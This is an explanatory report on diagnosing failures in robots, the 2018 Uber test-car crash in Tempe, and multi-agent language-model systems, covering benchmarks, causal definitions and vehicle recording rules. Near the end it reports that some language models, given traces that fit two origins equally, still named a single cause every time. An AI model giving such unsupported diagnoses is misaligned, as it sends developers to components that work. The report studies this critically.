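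The experts also criticised some sample explanations. One planner had chosen a poor route to a shelf, and the explanation was that it would have found the better route with more than 30 seconds of computing time. The researchers had confirmed this by running the planner for longer, so the explanation passes Zeller's test of changing one thing and seeing the outcome change. Three experts still found it too shallow. They wanted to know why the better route took so long to find, for instance which constraint was hard to meet. One wrote that "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem".

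In another case, a planner failed because it could not satisfy its limits on speed, target position and collisions together. The explanation gave this reason along with a fix, which was to remove the speed limit and move the target 15 centimetres. That is enough information to get the robot moving, but three experts also wanted to know why the limits conflicted.

Seven of the 29 experts also wanted explanations to suggest changes, such as moving an object 2 centimetres closer. So experts want help with recovery, but not as a substitute for an explanation of the cause. To find causes themselves, they rerun the planner with a constraint removed, a different starting guess or a different algorithm. For a software bug, the researchers list analysing the code as the procedure.

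### Language models that summarise what happened

Large language models made it possible to explain failures without a fixed list of causes. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns a robot's recordings of colour and depth images, sound and its own state into text, and gives the text to GPT-4. Other software identifies objects, their condition and their relative positions, and labels sounds with phrases such as "something drops". REFLECT then keeps only the moments when something changed and writes a shorter summary of the situation at the end of each subgoal.

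GPT-4 first checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If it finds one that failed, it reads the detailed record of events up to that point and explains the failure. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. In one example, a robot tried to put a pot on a stove burner at 44 seconds, but its gripper was empty. GPT-4 traced the failure to the 36-second mark, when the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

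Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 that they recorded while a person remotely controlled a real arm in a toy kitchen. For failures in carrying out a plan, the results were:

| | Correct, informative explanation | Correct time of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 88% | 96% |
| Real arm | 69% | 94% |
| Real arm, without sound | 50% | 69% |

The simulator supplied the true identity and condition of every object, while the real recordings depended on recognition software that made mistakes. The explanations also helped with recovery in simulation, where GPT-4's new plans completed the task after 79% of these failures with an explanation and 42% without one.

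"Localisation" in this study means identifying when a failure happened, which is only part of finding a fault. An engineer who knows that the robot dropped the pot at 36 seconds still has to find out whether the grip was too weak, the arm moved too fast or a motor was worn. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries are less effective for failures of low-level control, because the summaries omit information needed to explain those failures. The researchers created the simulated failures on purpose, so there was no underlying defect for GPT-4 to find.

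Even identifying when a failure happened is hard for some newer models. *LabRobFail* (2026) found that four small open vision-language models identified the right time in only 6% to 14% of laboratory robot failures. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from specialised training, with its model, ARMOR, scoring up to 100% higher than earlier approaches on explanations. A language model gave the score by judging how well the explanations matched reference explanations, so it doesn't show that anyone could use them to find a fault.

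### One language model or several explainers

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) compared giving a language model all of a home-assistance robot's logs with a more selective approach. HEXAR has a separate explainer for each of the robot's modules, which handle planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. The navigation explainer is a language model that reads filtered logs, while the one for asking for help uses a causal model to identify what change would have led to success. A selector passes the user's question to the explainer for whichever module reported a failure. If none did, a language model picks the explainer.

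The researchers set up 20 situations, such as a blocked route or a person who refused to help, and varied the wording of the tasks and questions to get 180 test cases. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one.

| System | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
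| One language model with all the information | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |
| All the explainers, combined by a language model | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |

In one test, the robot had not brought coffee because it was on its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. The combined system reported this correctly but added that the plan was also wrong because it left out a trip to the kitchen to pick up the coffee. The plan was in fact correct, so an engineer would have had one real fault and one nonexistent fault to investigate.

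All three systems used Phi-4, a language model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so the error rates may not apply to the much larger models of late 2026. HEXAR's high score depends on the failure appearing in the module that caused it. If a bad plan sent the robot to a room it could not enter, the navigation module would report the failure, and the selector would pass the question to the navigation explainer.

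"Root cause" also means something shallower here than it would to an engineer. The researchers could make the robot's speech fail by lowering the time limit for speaking. HEXAR's speech explainer is a template that reports a timeout when a sentence is too long. That could help a user, who might ask for a shorter message, but the defect was the lowered time limit.

### Recovering without finding the fault

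Some systems let the user correct the robot's beliefs directly. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. If the robot can't open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, a language model explains this to the user. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the system overwrites the belief. This corrects the error but doesn't fix the fault in the robot's perception that caused it, so the robot could make the same mistake at the next drawer.

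Recovery also depends on what the helper knows. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), people playing a browser game acted on a robot's requests for help. Only some of them could see reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the requests, people with the information succeeded in 73.9% of trials and people without it in 57.5%. In a repair task where people wrote the requests, helpers without labels did better when the request described a part's colour or shape as well as naming it. A bystander who doesn't know the part names may therefore be unable to act on a request that names the right part.

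A robot may not need a diagnosis to recover from a failure. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated two robot arms opening a locked door, one turning a key while the other pushed. In 386 attempts the door stayed shut because the arms acted at different times, the push was too weak, or both. Correcting the timing and pushing harder every time, without any diagnosis, opened the door in 297 of these cases, the same number as a policy that was given the true cause. The only drawback of skipping the diagnosis was some unnecessary force, which could matter with a fragile door.

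When a vision-language model was asked for the cause of a failure, its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Qwen3-VL 8B received two camera images and was asked in three different ways whether the arm with the key had been late. With one wording, it distinguished late attempts from weak pushes almost perfectly, while with another it did no better than guessing.

For some attempts, no explanation based on the robot's sensors could have been reliable. When the arm with the key was late, the sensor data could not show whether the push would have been strong enough, because the force needed varied between attempts and the robot could not measure it. Bonin and colleagues could tell because their simulator set the force needed for each attempt. In 119 of the 386 attempts, the timing was wrong and the push was too weak. When the researchers replayed these attempts, correcting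 only the timing opened the door in 3, lowering only the force the door required opened it in none, and making both changes opened it in all 119.

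## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, reconstructed from recorded data

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. A vehicle operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to within fractions of a second, including how the software classified the woman at each moment.

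### How the software predicted movement

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class (a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane) and from the object's tracking history, the places where the software had already detected it. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car would slow down or steer away.

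When the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

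### The last six seconds

The table combines the NTSB's figures for speed, classification and predicted path. The "left lane" is the lane next to the car's.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
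| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

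At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then delayed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

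The car slowed slightly in the last second and a half because it had planned to turn right at the next junction. Someone looking only at the speeds could mistake this for a late response to the pedestrian.

### From the record to the faults

The recorded classifications reveal the first fault, a rule that discarded an object's tracking history each time its classification changed. Without earlier positions, the software could not tell which way the object was moving. It never predicted that the woman would walk across the road. After each change, it treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a little history, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane.

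The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software had a category for pedestrians, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. This fault is harder to connect to the crash, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's report attributes this in one place to her crossing away from a crosswalk, but says in another that the software could identify such pedestrians and would not predict that they would cross. The timeline shows which labels the software assigned but not what in the classifier produced them, so in Sheh and Monteath's terms, the explanation doesn't go as deep as the model.

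The third fault was in how the software handled emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or for a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

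The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so an engineer searching its log for error messages would have found none. The software was following its design. The rules it followed still count as faults by the standard of Uber's own practice, because the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

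### What the driving record could not show

The NTSB used footage from a camera facing the operator and her phone records to investigate why she didn't intervene, which the driving data can't explain. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

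The operator told investigators that she had been attending to a tablet that Uber had installed for reporting unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she had not used it for the last 19 minutes. Her explanation was that of the person who had made the decision, and investigators could reject it only because the tablet had kept its own record.

Investigators also examined whether an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer holding a bicycle, under the same street lighting. The driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. The NTSB took the bend in the road into account and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time.

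The findings about Uber's management came from interviews and company documents. Uber had no safety division for the test programme, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had started using one operator per car instead of two.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. These conclusions help a company or government decide how to run road tests, but an engineer who read only the probable cause would not learn that the software discarded tracking history.

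### Three explanations of the same crash

An execution explanation of the last six seconds could be "The car drove at about 44 mph in the right lane, slowed for a planned right turn, sounded an alert, and returned control to the operator." All of this is true, but it doesn't mention the pedestrian.

A tracing explanation would work backwards from the failure to brake: "The software detected no emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact because it had predicted that the object would stay still or follow the left lane. It made those predictions because it kept reclassifying the object and discarded the object's earlier positions each time." An engineer can use this explanation to find the rule that discards earlier positions and change it.

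Uber's reason for the one-second delay would serve as a justification. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, and it expected the operator to handle real emergencies. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in an experimental system. But Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, and the timeline shows that the car didn't alert her until the second was over.

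### Would the outcome have been different?

A timeline shows what happened before the crash, but not which events made a difference. The theory of *actual causation* deals with this question for a single event. In the version that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern set out, *X* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* and the outcome both happened.
2. If *X* had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they were, the outcome would not have happened.
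3. *X* includes nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it would meet the second condition.

The second condition can be written as

$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}',\ \vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}]\ \neg\varphi$$

Here *M* is a model of how the variables affect each other, *u* is the background situation and *φ* is the outcome. An arrow means setting a variable to a value by intervention. *X* gets a new value, while the variables in *W* keep their actual values. *W* can be empty.

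Two of the faults in the Tempe crash illustrate the test. The answers below are rough calculations from the recorded speeds, not NTSB findings.

The first candidate cause is the rule that discarded tracking history. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its own braking limits. If keeping the history would have let the software predict the woman's path by then, with her walk, the classifications and the operator's inattention unchanged, the car could have stopped in time, and the rule was a cause of the crash. The earlier positions may not have been enough for that prediction, because the software also predicted that a bicycle would follow its lane.

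The second candidate is the one-second delay. If Uber had removed only the delay, the software would still have calculated that it could not prevent the crash within its limits, so it would have slowed the car only gradually. If Uber had removed only the rule against braking hard in an unavoidable crash, the delay would still have blocked the brakes for that second. Only removing both rules would have made the car brake hard during that second, so by the third condition, the pair of rules is the cause of the missing braking.

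The two rules made the impact harder, but they were probably not a cause of the collision itself. Without both rules, the car would probably still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, because another limit allowed it to increase its braking only gradually. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Anyone using this test has to say which outcome they want to explain, in this case the collision or its severity.

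### Replaying the crash

Running software on the recorded data gives better evidence than a calculation. Uber fed the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. According to the company, this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash.

This doesn't show which fault mattered, because Zeller's test requires changing one thing at a time and the new software changed several. It kept tracking history, allowed for jaywalking and no longer delayed braking, and NTSB notes that it included other changes too. It also classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away, so it might have avoided her even if it had still discarded tracking history whenever a classification changed.

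Volvo ran a simulation that came closer to changing only one thing. The car had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this system active and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done worse in reality.

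Uber also couldn't simply have left Volvo's system on. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another when they conflicted. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help after the crash. So even if a replay shows that a change would have worked, the change may not have been available at the time.

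### Avoiding a failure and reproducing it

The two braking rules show why removing part of a cause may not prevent a failure. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers need different explanations for avoiding a failure and for reproducing it. They use simulated cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. A neural network steers each car, and the researchers treat the network as a black box that they can run but don't look inside.

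A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash when added to an empty track. A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full track changes the outcome, avoiding the crash.

In this example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles could not have caused it by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent it, but an engineer would learn little from that, since obstacle 6 is the one the car hit.

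With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets, too many to reasonably test for every crash. Yaacov and colleagues first remove obstacles at random in 50 simulations. They then give each obstacle a *responsibility* score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal changed the outcome. For example, an obstacle scores 1/2 if the smallest such set is a pair. The program removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, then puts back any that it did not need to remove.

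The researchers tested this on 15 track designs in two simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes per design. They didn't allow the program to remove the obstacle that the car hit. In every setting, the program needed fewer simulations than a search through sets of increasing size, but the reduction varied widely. On one wide, winding track with 16 obstacles, it needed 56 simulations instead of 232. On a curved track with 19 obstacles in MetaDrive, the more challenging simulator, it needed 324 instead of 340.

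The researchers also used necessary explanations to find small changes to a scene that would avoid the original crash. They compared this with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs, giving each method 400 simulations per crash. Necessary explanations led to the smallest changes in almost every setting. They also had the highest success rate in MetaDrive, but random changes succeeded just as often in the easier simulator.

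These explanations identify obstacles, not defects in the neural network. Moving obstacles 1 and 3 would get the car past this time, but its controller would be unchanged. In Tempe, "remove the pedestrian" would be as uninformative as "remove obstacle 6". To find a fault, an engineer would have to apply the same method to parts of the software, as in the example of the two braking rules. A sufficient explanation of the surroundings could still give the engineer a simpler scene in which to reproduce the failure.

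### How engineers debug driving systems

Shaw and colleagues divide the debugging of driving systems into four tasks: simplifying the scenario, locating the fault, explaining the failure and repairing the system. Simplifying means looking for the smallest part of a scenario that still produces the failure, which is close to looking for a sufficient explanation. One project they reviewed removes vehicles that had no effect on a crash, and another, ACAV, cuts long accident recordings down to the relevant frames.

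Engineers can then locate the fault in a module, a message or the code. In the Tempe crash, the module would be the software that classified objects and predicted their paths. The message would be one output, such as the prediction 2.5 seconds before impact that a bicycle would follow the left lane. The code would be the rule that discarded tracking history.

Several of the tools Shaw and colleagues reviewed automate some of this work by replaying a drive with changes, an approach researchers also use on AI agents. ROCAS, for example, alters both the traffic and the internal workings of the driving system to find which module's output went wrong first. Other projects repair faults by adjusting parameters or rearranging the rules that decide between competing functions. People still do some of the work by hand, as when one team went through an autonomous race car's logs to explain its crash,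 much as the NTSB did.

Methods for ordinary software often don't transfer well to driving systems. Rankings like Tarantula's need runs labelled as passing or failing, but a module runs many times during a single drive, and it is hard to label each run. Most of the tools for driving systems are also at an early stage. Of the 15 papers in the review, seven tested their methods in laboratory conditions, mostly in simulation, six used real-world data or settings, and two studied past bugs and repairs.

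The review covers only driving systems built from separate modules. An end-to-end system, which consists entirely of machine-learning models, may leave no record of mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in such detail because Uber's software produced and recorded intermediate results, such as how it classified an object.

### What the law requires cars to record

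Uber kept detailed records because it was developing the system. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules recorded only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and nothing about Uber's classifications. If a car on general sale crashes, investigators may have to rely on whatever data the law requires the car to record.

Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores information about a crash. The rule for approving these recorders in cars and vans, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves out the location, date and time, and any information about the driver. It also doesn't require data that the car has no sensor to provide.

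A new UN regulation goes further for self-driving cars by requiring a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and other major markets. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185.

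Reports differ on when the UN's global rules for self-driving cars take effect. UN News expected about a month after adoption, while CLEPA, which represents the European car-parts industry, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles gives January 2027, the most specific date from an official directly involved. The difference may arise because the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements.

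According to the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the storage system should record the time of events such as switching automated driving on or off. Around a collision or similar event, it should also continuously record data on the vehicle's movement and its sensors. An April 2026 correction to the draft regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, made images mandatory from seven seconds before to seven seconds after such an event. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that people should be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard.

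*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that these records can establish whether the car or a person was in control, and so who may be legally liable. They can also help investigators work out what happened. In Tempe, seven seconds of images and movement data would have covered the whole period from the first detection to the crash, and would have shown a woman crossing the road and a car that failed to brake for her. An engineer would also have needed the software's classifications and predicted paths to find the rule that discarded her tracking history.

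Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is broader and requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes further rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

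## Finding the step where a language-model agent went wrong

Agents built on language models work in a loop in which the model reads its task and the events so far, chooses an action such as a web search or a line of code, and receives the result as text. Many systems split the work among several agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer, which send each other messages. If the final answer is wrong, the developer may find no crash in the log, only a long series of steps that all seem plausible.

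### What an agent's trace contains

Researchers often call an agent's trace a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step: the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took (such as a tool call or file edit), and the result. A fuller trace also includes the instructions and messages each agent received, and enough of the system's state to restore an earlier point. The written reasoning is easy to read but may not match what produced the action. Fixing a problem in a software project often takes an agent more than 40 steps, and the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

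In a hypothetical short run, a user asks three agents to book a hotel room in Lyon for three nights from 4 May, for less than 400 euros in total:

| Step | Agent | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for a room in Lyon for three nights from 4 May | |
| 2 | Searcher | Calls the hotel search with the arrival date 05/04 | Offer H7, 110 euros a night |
| 3 | Searcher | Reports offer H7 at 110 euros a night | |
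| 4 | Planner | Works out a total of 330 euros and tells the booker to take H7 from 4 May | |
| 5 | Booker | Calls the booking tool with H7 and 4 May | "Offer not valid for these dates" |
| 6 | Planner | Tells the user that no suitable room is available | |

The searcher wrote the month first, but the search tool reads the day first, so the tool looked for rooms on 5 April. Steps 3 to 5 are reasonable responses to what came before them. The first sign of trouble is the message at step 5, three steps after the cause. That message points to the booker, even though the booker worked correctly.

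Suppose the search tool's description omits the date format the tool requires. Then the fault is in the description, the wrong date is the error, and the missing room is the failure. A developer who knows only that step 2 went wrong has not quite found the fault, but she has only the searcher's instructions and one tool's description left to read.

### Which step counts as decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this search into a benchmark called Who&When. Given the log of a failed run, a program has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. To define that step, the researchers imagine replacing one mistaken action with a correct one. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is decisive, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

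$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z(\tau) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Here *τ* is the original run, *τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>* is the run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the hotel run, correcting the date at step 2 would produce an offer valid for 4 May, and a booking if the offer costs less than about 133 euros a night. Correcting step 6 might also work, because the planner could have searched again before giving up, but the definition picks step 2, the earlier step.

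Under the definition, the steps before the correction stay the same, but the later ones change "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes even harmless slips decisive. If the planner had misspelt "Lyon" at step 1 without confusing anyone, correcting the spelling and making every later step correct would also turn the failure into a success. The annotators avoided this by judging which mistakes were serious, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective.

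Some failed runs have no decisive step if the later steps are left to run as they otherwise would after a correction. Suppose the booker also had an expired payment card on file. Correcting only the date would lead to a declined payment, and correcting only the card would still lead to an invalid offer. Both need correcting, as with the robot arms that pushed too late and too weakly. A run can also fail without any agent making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' annotators sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether the agent had missed the information or the site didn't have it.

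*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account which agents are supposed to catch mistakes. If the planner had been instructed to check the dates of every offer, the run would still have been recoverable after step 2, and the decisive step would be step 4, where the planner skipped the check. Both definitions are defensible, and fixing either the date format at step 2 or the missing check at step 4 would have got the user a room. But a program that answers "step 2" would be correct on only one of the two benchmarks.

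People also disagree when they apply the same definition. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone was persuaded. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. So some of the "wrong" steps that programs choose on these benchmarks are probably ones that an annotator also chose at first.

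### Asking a language model to find the step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The systems were trying to answer realistic questions from two existing collections, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, each for one question, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other runs have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents that can browse the web and read files.

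Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model read the logs. In the *all-at-once* strategy, the model gets the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* strategy, it gets one more step at a time and stops as soon as it sees a mistake. In *binary search*, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. These were the scores in 2025 with GPT-4o, averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

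| Strategy | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model saw the whole log, it was better at judging which agent was responsible, but it named the right step less often than a random guess would have. On the longest logs, all three strategies had close to zero accuracy at naming the step. The answers were more useful taken together. For Magentic-One, all three strategies named the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the annotators. A developer using these answers to decide which agent to improve first would have chosen correctly, even though most of them named the wrong step.

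*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one reason programs pick the wrong step. Later steps build on the mistake and often look worse than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover in the following steps also went wrong. A program that scores each step separately will tend to choose one of those later steps instead of the click.

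*DeFA* (2026) tries to deal with this by first drawing a graph of how an error spreads from step to step. For each candidate step, a language model then judges whether a correct action was possible there and whether it would have rescued the run. In one example, a web agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant wrongly compares two of the rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears three steps later, as in the hotel run. DeFA chose step 16, as the annotators had. But the language model only predicts how the corrected run would go, and DeFA doesn't rerun the agents to check.

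Newer models are much better at the task than GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues published results for several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026). The table gives the share of Who&When runs in which each model identified the right step. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
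| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The scores for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single run, and the ranking of the models is weak evidence of which is better. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the long runs, so it is already a fair guide to which part of a system to inspect.

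Specialised methods score in the same range. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant details from a trace before a language model reads it, and reports that its best combination of methods scores 72.3% for identifying the agent and 50.0% for identifying the step. As of late 2026, a developer can expect a good method to find the annotated step in about half of short runs and roughly a third of long ones. The developer can use that result to choose where to start reading the trace, but it is too unreliable to determine what to change.

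### What a trace has to include

The table for the hotel run includes the date the searcher sent to the search tool. If the log had contained only what each agent reported, step 2 would read "Found offer H7 at 110 euros a night", and nobody could tell from the log that anything had gone wrong before step 5.

Who&When's logs have a similar gap, because they contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues reviewed its 184 failures and judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them from outputs alone. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, by intercepting all the traffic between the agents and their language models. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single coding agent. For each step, it records the full input, the output and any tool calls. It also includes each agent's instructions, the system's design, and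 a working copy that developers can rerun.

The researchers then removed parts of the traces and measured how well an AI agent that searches through them could still find the cause:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

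The rise from 17% to 30% is 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76.5%. Most of that gain comes from the inputs. Naming the agent at fault depends much less on the inputs, presumably because the outputs already show roughly what each agent was supposed to do. Even with the full trace, the method chose the wrong step in seven out of ten runs, so better records solve only part of the problem.

Many developers monitor their agents with general-purpose telemetry, which records events, timings and error codes in a standard format such as OpenTelemetry. OpenInference adds conventions for AI applications. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests whether such records are enough to find where a failure began.

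The researchers generated workflows in which a system has to update one record, such as a customer's order. In the faulty runs, one component picks a valid reference that belongs to a different record, much as offer H7 was a real offer for the wrong dates. The mistake has no effect for several steps. Then the system looks up the reference, updates the wrong record without any error message, and fails a final check. Because the researchers planted the faults, they knew where each failure began and did not need annotators to agree on it.

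Five leading language models read these traces in several versions. With the full trace, they found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that translate directly into the two standard formats, they could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. When the researchers deleted only the content of the decisions (which reference a component had picked), every model scored zero. This deletion made the traces in each matched pair identical, although their faults were in different places, so no reader could have told them apart.

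The workflows are artificial and contain one family of faults, so the percentages probably won't apply to other systems. The test also used the standard formats with only their generic fields. A developer could add the missing fields, but her dashboard won't show that they are missing, because it detects failures just as well without them.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models traces that fitted two origins equally well, so the right response was to decline to choose. Instructions to check the evidence before answering reduced the share of unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the models. The other two still named a single origin every time. An unsupported answer is worse for a developer than no answer, because it can send her to a component that works.

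### Checking each step against constraints

Some methods check each step against explicit conditions instead of asking a language model for an overall verdict. According to Zhu and Pu, one such method, AgentRx, uses constraints to find the critical step and comes with 115 hand-labelled failed runs. The runs cover structured sequences of software calls, the handling of technical incidents, and open-ended work with websites and files. For the hotel run, one constraint could be that the arrival date in the search must match the date in the user's request. Step 2 would be the first to violate it, so the developer would learn which step went wrong and why.

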